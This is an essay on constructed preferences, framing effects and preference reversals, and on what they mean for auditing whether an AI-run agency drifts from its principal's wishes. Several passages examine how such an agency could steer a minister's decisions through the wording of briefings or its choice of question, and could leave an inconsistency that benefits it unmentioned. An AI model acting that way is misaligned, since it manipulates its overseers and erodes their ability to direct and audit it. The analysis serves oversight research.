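# Constructed Preferences, Framing Effects and Whether a Principal Has a Fixed Wish Against Which Drift Can Be Measured

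## What does it mean to measure an organization against what its principal wants?

A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked for it, rather than one they already have and report. The idea came from psychology experiments, starting in the late 1960s, in which people ranked the same options differently when the experimenters changed the wording or the way of asking. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed this work in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) and concluded that people often construct their preferences while they answer. This makes it harder to judge whether an organization is still doing what the people it works for want, because they may have formed that want while reading something the organization wrote.

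The principal is the person or body that an organization acts for and whose directions it should follow, such as a minister or a board of directors. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI systems do most of the work and prepare most of the decisions. Its principal learns the facts and options from a briefing, a text or presentation that the organization's own AI systems usually prepare. Drift is a growing gap between what the organization does and what its principal wants. To measure drift, an auditor compares what the organization does with a statement of what the principal wants, called the baseline.

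### Why the baseline has to stay put

To find drift, an auditor checks on more than one date whether what the organization does matches what the principal wants. If the principal's wishes change along with the organization's conduct, the auditor will find no discrepancy on any of those dates.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes an old puzzle about a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with one more grain than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but anyone can taste the difference between the first and the last. If an agency added a grain a month and its minister compared each cup only with last month's, the minister would never taste any drift. To tell how sweet the coffee had become, the minister would need to have kept the first cup or a good description of it.

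Other kinds of measurement also assume that the thing being measured is fixed. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988, reprinted 2012) uses the example of weight. To find out which of two objects is heavier, someone can compare them on a pan balance or weigh each one separately. Both methods should give the same answer, because each object has a definite weight before anyone weighs it. The classical theory of preference likewise assumes that each person has a definite ranking and that every sound method of asking reveals the same one.

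A principal's wishes can change, because ministers learn things and governments fall. The baseline can be revised every year and still be used to measure drift, provided that the organization being measured did not cause the revision by the way it put the question.

### The standard picture of a preference

Economists usually assume that a person's preferences are complete and transitive. Two invariance conditions stand behind that assumption, and economists state them less often.

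Completeness means that for any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. A diner with complete preferences can say, for any two dishes on a menu, which she prefers or that she is indifferent, meaning she finds each at least as good as the other. Real people often have incomplete preferences and lose nothing by it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who knows that she wants the first of five objects has no need to rank the other four. But when a minister's favorite plan falls through, the agency needs her ranking of the remaining plans, which she never worked out.

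A person's ranking of options can also have different kinds of gaps. Some can be filled in only one way once the person reflects or learns more, so there was a preference to discover. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing about the person determines which. Still others are never filled. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. The second kind is a problem for measuring drift, because whoever helps the principal fill the gap also influences what she ends up wanting.

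Transitivity means that a person who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. The standard illustration of what goes wrong without it is a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A and pays to exchange it for C. Then she pays to exchange C for B, and B for A. She now holds the stamp she came with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works only if money can always be traded against stamps and the collector never stops paying, so it is weaker as a proof that transitivity is rational than it first looks. (The coffee cups are themselves a counterexample, since a drinker can be indifferent between all neighbors and not between the ends.)

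If a principal has a complete and transitive ranking of a short list of options, one can give each option a number, its utility, so that the preferred option always has the higher number. The numbers give only the order of the options. An auditor can use them to count how often the agency did something the principal ranks below an available alternative, and to track whether that count rises. To measure how far the agency's actions are from what the principal wants, the auditor needs a finer scale. Decision theorists since Frank Ramsey in the 1920s have built such scales from people's preferences between gambles. This is a problem here because some of the best-known effects of wording occur in choices between gambles.

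The two invariance conditions concern how the question is asked. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same choice. A doctor can tell a patient that 90 of 100 people live through lung cancer surgery and the period just after it, or that 10 of 100 die. The patient's choice between surgery and radiation should not depend on which sentence the doctor uses, but it often does. Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) reports a study in which more people chose radiation, which carries no risk of immediate death, when they read the figures for both treatments as deaths rather than as survivors.

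Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Someone who would choose a red car over a blue one if both were free should also say they would pay more for the red one. Someone who chooses the red car but says they would pay more for the blue one shows a preference reversal. A minister faces both kinds of question in an ordinary month, when she chooses between two programs at one meeting and sets a budget for each at another.

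Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind rational choice by how hard they are to reject. Theorists have built respectable models without transitivity, but invariance is so basic that most models assume it in the way they write down the options instead of listing it as an axiom. Slovic concludes that unless a person's preferences stay the same across equivalent descriptions and equivalent ways of asking, no utility numbers can represent them. The auditor who needs a baseline then has a different list of numbers for each way of asking the question, and no rule for choosing among them.

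### An invented case: 600 clinics

In an invented example, a minister directs an AI-run agency that looks after public clinics, and a budget cut has put 600 of them at risk. The agency has found two plans. Plan A keeps 200 clinics open for certain. Plan B has a one-third chance of keeping all 600 open and a two-thirds chance of keeping none.

The agency can brief the minister truthfully in at least two ways. In the "kept" briefing it writes that under Plan A 200 clinics stay open, and that under Plan B there is a one-third chance that 600 stay open and a two-thirds chance that none does. In the "closed" briefing it writes that under Plan A 400 clinics close, and that under Plan B there is a one-third chance that none closes and a two-thirds chance that 600 close. The minister picks Plan A after the kept briefing and Plan B after the closed one. (The numbers are those of a problem about a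 deadly disease in Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, from 1981, with clinics in place of lives.)

A frame is one of several ways to describe the same options, and a framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in frame. The two briefings are equivalence frames, which present the same facts and numbers in different words. An agency could also use an emphasis frame, which selects or stresses some true facts over others, for example by opening with a page on one village that would lose its only doctor. The clinic case deliberately excludes emphasis frames. Neither briefing contains a false statement or is missing a number.

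Both plans keep 200 clinics open on average, since one third of 600 is 200. A minister who cared only about the average would be indifferent, and could pick A on Monday and B on Thursday without being inconsistent. So the example must also stipulate that her choices are firm. After a kept briefing she would choose Plan A over Plan B even if Plan A kept only 190 clinics open, and after a closed briefing she would choose Plan B even though Plan A keeps 200 open.

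A minister like that has the stamp collector's problem. She approves Plan A. The agency sends a briefing that describes the plans by clinics closed, and she switches to Plan B. It then sends one that describes them by clinics kept, in which Plan A now keeps only 190, and she switches back. She has approved every step, and ten clinics have been lost for no benefit. A real minister would probably notice by the third briefing. The same cycle would be much harder to spot if it were spread over two years and a dozen programs, and it could happen without anyone in the agency, human or machine, intending it.

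### Choice, state of mind, considered judgment

"What the minister wants" can mean at least three different things, and the clinic case pulls them apart.

What a principal wants can mean what she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, and some economists still read the theory that way. This definition suits an auditor because signed decisions are on file. But economists who infer preferences from choices need those choices to be consistent. Their usual minimum is the weak axiom of revealed preference, which the minister's decisions on file violate. Under this axiom, a person who chooses X when Y is available must not elsewhere choose Y and reject X when both are available.

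Her choices would be consistent if we counted "Plan A, described by clinics kept" and "Plan A, described by clinics closed" as separate options, since she would never have faced the same choice twice. But her record would then be useless as a baseline, because it would rank descriptions rather than the plans the agency has to carry out, and the agency picks the descriptions.

"Wants" can also mean the state of mind behind the choice. Philosophers who take this view distinguish preferences from choices, because what a person chooses depends on her beliefs as well as on what she values. They add that people have preferences about things they will never get to choose, such as which lottery prize to win. This fits how people talk about drift. The minister may care a great deal about rural clinics even though no paper about them ever reached her desk. An agency that quietly ran them down would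 be drifting from what she wants without contradicting any decision she had made.

Nobody can observe the principal's state of mind directly, and asking her about it takes words, whose framing can affect her answer. There may also be no settled state to find. Slovic opens his review with a passage in which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compare views of value to three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Slovic's evidence mostly supports the third view. The problem is worse when the principal is a body such as a cabinet or a board. On the strict version of the mental view, institutions have no states of mind, so such a body can choose, but there is no wish behind its choice that the agency could fail to carry out.

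The remaining meaning is an all-things-considered judgment, the ranking a person reaches after weighing everything that matters to her, such as cost, travel times and the risk of losing everything in the clinics case. Some philosophers go further and ask what she would prefer if she had all the relevant information, were calm and made no errors of reasoning. For the clinics, that might mean asking what a minister would choose after reading both briefings side by side and seeing that they describe the same two plans. Most people would probably say this is the want that should count.

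The principal's ideally considered preferences are also the hardest to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy way to work out such preferences from a person's actual preferences and circumstances. Someone has to supply the full information, and in an AI-run agency the agency does so by default. Careful thought doesn't guarantee a single answer either. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that reasons do not come with weights already attached, and that deciding is partly a matter of assigning them. If he was right, the minister's considered judgment may depend on the occasion as much as her quick one does.

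### Which order binds the agency?

Suppose the agency sends the minister only the closed briefing, she signs Plan B, and the agency carries it out exactly. An auditor who takes her signed choice as the baseline finds no drift. The auditor would also find no drift if the agency sent only the kept briefing, she signed Plan A, and the agency carried that out. Yet the agency's choice of wording decided whether 600 communities faced a gamble or a certain loss of 400 clinics.

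Checking the agency's actions against the principal's latest order reveals disobedience, but not how the agency's briefing shaped that order. Her earliest order is no better as a standard, because the agency wrote the briefing for that one too.

The minister herself would probably not defend both orders. Tversky and Kahneman count two descriptions as equivalent when the decision maker would, on reflection, see them as describing the same problem, and a minister with both briefings in front of her could hardly deny that they do. She would have to withdraw one order, but the invariance conditions don't determine which.

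## Why do people rank the same two options differently when asked in different ways?

In the best-known violation of procedure invariance, people choose one of two bets and then put a higher price on the other. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, used a pair of bets that makes the problem easy to see. The safer bet gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average they pay almost the same:

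- Safer bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) ÷ 36 = $3.86
- Long shot: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) ÷ 36 = $3.85

Suppose a woman says she would rather play the safer bet than the long shot. Later someone gives her a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. She asks, say, $3.75 for the safer bet and $6 for the long shot. If these prices are accurate, she is indifferent between the long shot and $6, and between the safer bet and $3.75. She prefers $6 to $3.75, so by transitivity she should prefer the long shot, which she turned down. Either her preferences are circular, or at least one of her prices differs from what the bet is worth to her when she chooses.

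### From the laboratory to the casino

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern before testing for it. They had noticed in earlier work that people's choices between bets mostly followed the chances of winning, while their prices mostly followed the size of the prize. So they built pairs in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. In their first experiment, 173 students chose from each pair, did about an hour of other work, and then named a selling price for each bet on its own. Of these students, 127 set a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

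The students rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4. The average was close to 3, and it was as high for the choices they later reversed as for the others, so they were not just choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

Careless answers don't explain the result either. Suppose students truly prefer the safer bet in a share p of cases, both when choosing and when pricing, but sometimes slip at either stage. Lichtenstein and Slovic could work out p × (1 − p) from how often each combination of answers came up, and for the first experiment they got 0.295. That product can't exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits the data exactly. If p were one half, which comes closest, the two kinds of reversal should have been equally common. But students chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent.

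Nobody in that experiment played for money, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran 14 more students one at a time, with a roulette wheel and real winnings. Each student made the choices and set the prices three times, and the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers before he gave the final, binding one. The rules also made it best for a student to state the lowest price he would really accept. The wheel produced a random offer for the bet. If the offer was at least his stated price, he sold the bet for the amount offered; otherwise he played it. A student who asked too much therefore risked keeping a bet he would rather have sold. Six of the 14 still reversed in every pair where they chose the safer bet, and five more reversed in some.

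The effect depends on the kind of price people give. In another of the 1971 experiments, students named the most they would pay to play a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, and there were fewer reversals. Selling prices for long shots had averaged $3.56 above the bets' expected value, whereas buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. Even so, 46 of the 66 students whose answers could be analyzed reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one.

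In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1973), Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same preference reversals among experienced gamblers playing for real money at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. The reversals appeared both with bets that lose money on average and with bets that make money.

The economists Grether and Plott designed their own experiments to discredit the psychologists' results as far as economics was concerned. They considered whether the stakes had been too low, whether the words "selling price" had set people haggling out of habit, and whether subjects behaved oddly because psychologists were running the study. They could not eliminate the effect. When students chose the safer bet, those paid a flat fee reversed their preference 56 percent of the time, and those playing for money did so 70 percent of the time. But the students playing for money chose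 the safer bet less often, so reversals made up about a quarter of all pairs in both groups. Grether and Plott accepted that the finding conflicted with preference theory, but they kept the theory because no rival applied as broadly.

### Circular preferences or unreliable prices?

If the reversals came from circular preferences, an auditor could not build a baseline even from a principal's choices alone. But if they came from the prices, her choices might still form an orderly ranking that disagrees with her budgets. In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these cases apart. They added a sum of cash to each pair of bets and had people choose between the two bets and between the cash and each bet.

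They then looked at reversals in which the cash amount fell between the person's two prices, as $5 does for the woman above. Her prices imply that she should choose the long shot over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. Comparing these with her actual choices shows what causes the reversal.

| Long shot or $5? | Safer bet or $5? | What went wrong | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | She priced the long shot too high | 65.5% |
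| $5 | Safer bet | She priced the long shot too high and the safer bet too low | 18.4% |
| Long shot | Safer bet | She priced the safer bet too low | 6.1% |
| Long shot | $5 | Her choices run in a circle | 10.0% |

In Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's study, only one reversal in ten came from circular choices, and about 84 percent involved too high a price for the long shot. In 1987 the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra had shown that selling against a random offer rewards honest prices only if people obey a disputed axiom of expected utility theory. The study avoided this problem by using the stated prices only to decide which of two bets a person would play, and the reversals still occurred.

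"Too high" here means too high compared with the same person's choices when offered cash. Someone who trusted the prices more could say that people undervalue long shots when they choose. The experiment shows that the disagreement is between choosing and pricing, but it can't show which of them to believe.

### Why the long shot gets a high price

The most likely explanation for the prices is scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to a feature when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes are in dollars, as prices are, but chances of winning are not, so people would give the prize more weight when pricing a bet than when choosing between bets.

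A seller pricing the long shot starts from the $16 prize, because it is already in dollars, then lowers it to allow for the 25 in 36 chance of losing. There is no obvious way to convert that chance into dollars, so she makes a rough cut and doesn't cut enough. For the safer bet she starts from $4, and her error is small because she will almost certainly win, which makes the right price close to $4. When she chooses between the bets, she doesn't have to give a dollar figure, so she has no particular reason to start from the prize.

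One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students defended his price for a long shot by pointing out that it was less than half the prize. The experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was much less than one half. "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29," he replied. (The bet had 7 chances in 36 of winning and 29 of losing.)

Their figures are consistent with his view. Across 49 pairs of bets, the higher the ratio of the long shot's prize to the safer bet's prize, the more often students put a higher price on the long shot (correlation 0.55). This ratio had no bearing on which bet they chose. Choices depended on the possible losses, which had no effect on the relative prices. Students chose the safer bet 73 percent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger loss, and 34 percent of the time when the safer bet did.

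Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found the same kind of reversal outside gambling, between payments that were due at different dates and involved no chance. People tended to choose a smaller sum that came sooner but to put a higher price on a larger sum that came later.

### Why choices favor whatever matters most

When people choose between two options, they lean toward the one that is better on the attribute they consider most important. Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. In one example, they told people that traffic accidents in Israel killed about 600 people a year and described two safety programs. Program X would reduce deaths to 500 a year and cost $55 million annually, while Program Y would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. About two thirds of those asked to choose picked Program X.

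Other people did a task called matching, in which they saw the same table with one number missing and had to fill it in so that the two programs were equally good. Suppose the missing number is the cost of Program X, and someone writes $40 million. She thinks X is as good as Y at that cost, so she must prefer Y when X costs its real $55 million. Only 4 percent of this group gave an answer that put Program X ahead.

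Program X saves 70 more people than Program Y for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people who chose between the programs were willing to pay that, but nearly everyone who filled in a number was not. When people choose, they can simply say that lives matter more than money, which is easy to defend afterwards. To fill in a number, they have to decide how much money a life is worth in this case, and they give the cost more attention.

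Governments also score plans, and scores seem to fall between choices and budgets in how much weight they give the most important attribute. Fischer and Hawkins compared several ways of asking in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993). The most important attribute had the most weight when people chose an option or said how strongly they preferred it, and the least when they did a matching task or gave a value in money. Its weight in ratings on a scale was in between. We would therefore expect a minister who cares most about safety to favor the safest plan most when she picks a plan, somewhat less when she scores the plans, and least when she sets their budgets.

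### Side by side or one at a time

The bet experiments changed both the task and how the bets were shown. Students saw both bets together when they chose, but priced each bet alone. One student told Lichtenstein and Slovic that his view of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something."

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, tested this part separately by asking for the same kind of answer, the price a person would pay, in every condition. In one study students imagined buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those with the clean copy offered more than those with the torn one. (Taken alone, the difference in the one-at-a-time groups was weak and could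 have been chance. The change between seeing them together and seeing them apart was much too large for that.)

Hsee argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. A student who sees only one dictionary relies on the condition of its cover because she can judge that. When she sees both dictionaries together, she can compare the number of entries and gives that more weight.

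Hsee found the same thing with job applicants. Students at the University of Illinois at Chicago set salaries for programmers who would work in a language called KY. One applicant had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. The students knew how good a 4.9 was at their university but had little idea whether 10 programs was many. They offered clearly more to the applicant with better grades when they saw the two separately, but leaned toward the more experienced one when they saw them together. For a real employer, 70 programs would probably be the better evidence.

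The effect went away when Hsee supplied the missing comparison. He asked students to price compact disc players, with sound quality given as a distortion figure that few of them could interpret. They offered more for the player with better sound when they saw both players, but more for the one that held more discs when they saw only one. He then gave another group one added sentence stating the range of distortion figures on the market, from best to worst. That group preferred the player with better sound whether they saw both players or only one.

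None of these studies showed one person contradicting themselves, because different students saw the items together and apart. But the direction of the shift is predictable, and Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein later found such shifts across a large number of studies. Whether people see the options together may also explain part of the original puzzle with bets. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien varied this for both choices and selling prices in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* (2004). People preferred the riskier gamble under both ways of asking when they saw the gambles separately, and the safer one when they saw them together. This suggests that some of the apparent difference between choosing and pricing comes from whether people have another gamble to compare.

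### Does experience in a market cure it?

Most people in these experiments answered a few questions and lost little or nothing by being inconsistent. Economists have objected that such participants are a poor model of anyone who makes these decisions for a living.

Chu and Chu, in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (1990), took money from people whose preferences reversed. Using the prices from the opening example, the experimenter sells the woman the long shot for $6, the price she put on it. She prefers the safer bet, so he lets her exchange the long shot for it. Then he buys the safer bet back for $3.75. He now has both bets and $2.25 of her money, and can start over. After a few rounds, people stopped reversing.

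In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) got a similar result without a trader trying to exploit anyone. People priced bets in repeated auctions and saw the market's response after every round. Early on, reversals were as lopsided as in the older experiments. By the fifth round, the prices mostly agreed with people's choices, and the remaining reversals were about equally common in both directions, as they would be if people were just making mistakes. Collins and James (2015) also credit Cox and Grether with reducing the number of reversals, which Grether and Plott's changes of method had failed to do. Plott later argued that this kind of practice lets people discover preferences they already had.

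This is good evidence against the idea that people can't help reversing, but it should reassure a minister much less. The students with the roulette wheel also had repetition, real money and every chance to correct themselves, yet most of them still reversed. But they got little feedback on their prices. They saw a price tested against a random offer in at most 12 practice trials, and the experimenter played none of the bets that counted until they had named all their final prices. In the auctions people got feedback every round, and in the Chu and Chu experiment they saw themselves losing money.

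A minister who approves a rail line does it once. The results arrive years later, mixed up with the effects of everything else that has happened, and she never learns what the rejected line would have done. She is like a bidder who takes part in the first round of the auction but never reaches the fifth. She also has no trader to show her what the inconsistency costs. If her agency gained from the inconsistency, through a larger budget or an easier program, it would have no reason to point it out.

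The nearest substitute is for someone to tell her about the inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained it to 11 of the students from the roulette experiment and, if that didn't work, walked them through the money pump. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did after the money pump, and two refused to change anything. This is encouraging, because it suggests that most people want to be consistent once they see the problem. But the experimenter pressed harder the longer a student held out, so it's hard to know how far the new answers were the student's own. In an AI-run agency, the same systems that wrote the briefing would probably do the explaining.

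Lichtenstein and Slovic were reluctant to call the reversals irrational. Rough methods of pricing save effort and usually do little harm, provided that nobody sets up choices to exploit them. A minister whose agency decides what to ask her, and in what form, can't assume that nobody will.

### Choosing in one report, budgeting in another

Suppose a transport minister gets the two road safety programs in January and approves Program X, which prevents 70 more deaths a year than Program Y and costs $43 million more. In June she has to state in a budget paper the most she would spend to prevent 70 more deaths a year. She writes $30 million, which implies that she prefers Program Y. People who have to name a figure typically answer as she does.

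An auditor who takes the June figure as the baseline will report that the agency is overspending on road safety by $13 million a year. If the agency cut the program to fit the June figure, an auditor who used the January decision would report that it had abandoned a program the minister chose. Both auditors would find a gap, though the only thing that changed for the minister was the question she was asked. An AI system that learned her priorities from past budgets and then used them to pick programs would make the same mistake on a larger scale. Lichtenstein and Slovic warned in 1971 against trusting values inferred from either bids or choices, because those values are likely to change with the method.

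The auditor can avoid false alarms by recording how the agency asked each question, and by comparing choices only with choices and budgets only with budgets. But the agency still decides which question to ask. It can request a budget figure if it wants the cheaper program, or a choice if it wants the one that saves more lives. It can also decide whether the minister sees two plans in one paper or in separate papers a month apart. Hsee similarly advises job applicants to seek a side-by-side comparison if their strengths are hard to judge alone, and to avoid one if their strengths are obvious.

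The minister can make this harder by asking for both plans in the same paper, with the usual range for any unfamiliar figure, and by both choosing a plan and naming a budget before she signs. If the two answers agree, the auditor has a ranking that doesn't depend on which of those questions the agency chose to ask. If they disagree, she has not yet decided what 70 lives a year are worth to her department, and the auditor shouldn't treat either answer as her decision.

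## Why does the wording of an outcome change the choice?

The best-known framing effect comes from the disease problem, which is also the source of the numbers in the clinic case. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine an outbreak of an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programs to combat it and assume that the figures for both were exact.

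| Version | Sure program | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved. 72% chose this. | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that nobody will. 28% chose this. |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die. 22% chose this. | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will. 78% chose this. |

As in the clinic case, both versions describe the same two programs. Each student read only one version, so no student gave contradictory answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently after reading the other version.

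### How prospect theory explains the switch

Tversky and Kahneman explained the switch with prospect theory, their 1979 model of risky choice. In the older expected utility theory, people value final outcomes, such as how many of the 600 are alive at the end. In prospect theory, they value gains and losses measured from a reference point, which the wording can set. Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" starts from 600 deaths and counts the survivors as a gain, while someone who reads "400 people will die" starts from no deaths and counts the dead as a loss.

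The value of a gain or loss grows more slowly than its size. The step from $10 to $20 feels bigger than the step from $110 to $120, whether the money is coming in or going out. On a graph, this makes the value curve concave for gains and convex for losses. The curve is also steeper for losses, because people mind losing a sum more than they enjoy gaining it. This loss aversion helps explain why the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

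Tversky and Kahneman quantified the curve in 1992. Kühberger reports in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (2023) that a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88. These formulas give the following results for the disease problem.

| Version | Value of the sure program | Value of the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 = 105.9 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 = 92.8 | Sure program |
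| Lives lost | −2.25 × 400^0.88 = −438.5 | ⅔ × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) = −417.7 | Gamble |

Loss aversion plays no part in this switch, because the factor of 2.25 applies equally to both options in the lower row. The switch comes from the bend in the curve. Saving 600 people feels only 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so a one-third chance of it isn't good enough. The deaths of 600 people feel only 1.43 times as bad as the deaths of 400, so a two-thirds chance of them seems the lesser evil. (The calculation leaves out a further part of the theory. People give too little weight to moderate and high probabilities, which pushes their choices in the same direction in both versions.)

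By the same formulas, a minister would accept Plan A if it kept at least 173 of the 600 clinics open when she reads about clinics kept, but she would require at least 222 when she reads about clinics closed. If the plan would keep a number between those figures, the agency's choice of wording determines whether she accepts it.

### Which frames does a briefing contain?

*All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) sorts framing effects into three types. In a risky-choice frame, such as the disease problem, the writer describes a safe option and a risky one in terms of either gains or losses. In an attribute frame, the writer describes one feature in positive or negative terms, for example by calling the same ground beef 80 percent lean or 20 percent fat. In a goal frame, the writer recommends an action by stating either what people gain from it or what they lose without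 it.

An emphasis frame changes which considerations the reader has in mind. The political scientist James Druckman's example is government help for the poor, which a writer can present as a humanitarian act or as a matter of public spending. Someone who supports it under one description but not the other hasn't broken description invariance, because the two descriptions bring up different facts.

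A real briefing would usually contain all of these. A paper on a rail line might report that 92 percent of trains ran on time, warn that waiting a year would forfeit a grant, compare a safe upgrade with a risky one, and open by describing a town that has no other public transport. Emphasis probably matters most in practice, since any briefing leaves out most of what the agency knows. But a minister who changes her mind after an emphasis frame can say that she learned something relevant. It is harder to see what she could have learned from reading that 8 percent of trains ran late instead of that 92 percent ran on time, so equivalence frames are the better test of whether wording alone can change a choice.

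### How well does the effect hold up?

Psychologists usually report the size of a framing effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If a change of wording raises the share of people choosing an option from 36 to 64 percent, d is roughly 0.6.

Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants and found an average d of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalyzed the data with p-curve, which estimates the effect from statistically significant results alone, to correct for journals' tendency to reject studies that find no effect. The corrected estimate was 0.52. Such a correction would not usually raise an estimate, but variation in the effect between studies may partly explain the increase. P-curve estimates the average effect among studies with significant results, which is probably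 higher than the average among all studies.

Better evidence comes from projects that reported every result. In the 2014 Many Labs project, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, the disease problem produced a framing effect of d = 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

The effect is real, but the 50-point gap found in 1981 was unusually large. Across more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63 percent of people chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as gains and 41 percent when they were described as losses, a gap of 22 points. Another team varied the numbers, the probabilities, the order of the options and the subject, from human lives to crops, and found an average gap of about 26 points. If ministers respond like these participants, a change of wording would change at least one in five of their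 choices between a safe plan and a gamble of this kind.

The evidence for other frames is more mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Framming Effect* (Piñon and Gambara, 2005) found an effect size (d) of 0.26 for attribute frames and 0.44 for goal frames, but later meta-analyses found a goal-framing effect of about 0.10 or no reliable effect. For moral judgments, McDonald (2021) combined 109 articles and found a d of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias.

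Most of these studies used short invented scenarios. Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, took 1,000 real texts with a clear positive or negative tone and reframed each one positively or negatively. People's ratings of the texts shifted, more so after positive reframing, and the ratings of eleven language models shifted in a similar way. An AI system that summarizes reports from elsewhere in an agency may therefore respond to their wording before the minister reads anything. However, a change in how people rate a text's tone does not necessarily change what they choose. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food, framing had a large effect on people's attitudes (d = 0.82) and almost none on what they intended to do (d = 0.05).

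### Do both versions give the reader the same facts?

In the disease problem, the gamble is described with both of its possible results, but the sure option, "200 people will be saved", leaves the reader to infer what happens to the other 400. When Kühberger added that 400 people would not be saved, the framing effect disappeared. It also disappeared when he instead left the possibility that nobody is saved out of the gamble's description.

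Prospect theory doesn't predict this, because the extra words don't change any outcome. Fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, fits it better. It holds that people reduce the numbers to their gist. When the wording describes lives saved, the choice becomes "some people are saved" against "some people are saved or nobody is", and the sure option looks better. When it describes deaths, the choice becomes "some people die" against "some people die or nobody does", and the gamble looks better. If the sure option mentions both the saved and the dead, the comparison is no longer so simple.

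A large test suggests that descriptions giving only half of an outcome explain only part of the framing effect. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested 81 versions of the framing experiment on more than 1,400 people, pairing each of nine descriptions in terms of gains with each of nine in terms of losses. Whether the descriptions contained good news, bad news or both explained much of the variation in people's choices, but a considerable framing effect remained when all the combinations counted equally.

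The psychologist David Mandel (2014) argued that readers misread the numbers. If someone takes "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, the sure program may save more than the gamble does on average. If she takes "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the sure program may save fewer. Choosing differently would then be sensible, because the two versions would describe different programs. Mandel asked people how they had read the number in a similar problem, and 64 percent answered "at least". Those who had read it as an exact figure showed no framing effect. But participants answered after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look reasonable.

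Mandel also tried adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58 percent chose the sure option when it was described as lives saved and 26 percent when it was described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59 and 43 percent. The gap was much smaller, but each group had only about 38 people, so the reduction could easily have been due to chance. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" with his own students for years. In his two most recent classes, 63 percent chose to save 200 for sure, and 25 percent chose to let 400 die for sure.

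Mandel's account may explain some people's answers, but it can't explain why the effect persists when the options say "exactly", or why it occurs with gambles for money, where few people would read a prize of $500 as "at least $500". Language can't fully explain framing effects either. Starlings that had learned to expect one food pellet or seven later chose between a guaranteed four pellets and an even chance of two or six. They showed a framing effect much like the human one, though their reference point came from experience rather than wording.

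### What does a choice of words give away?

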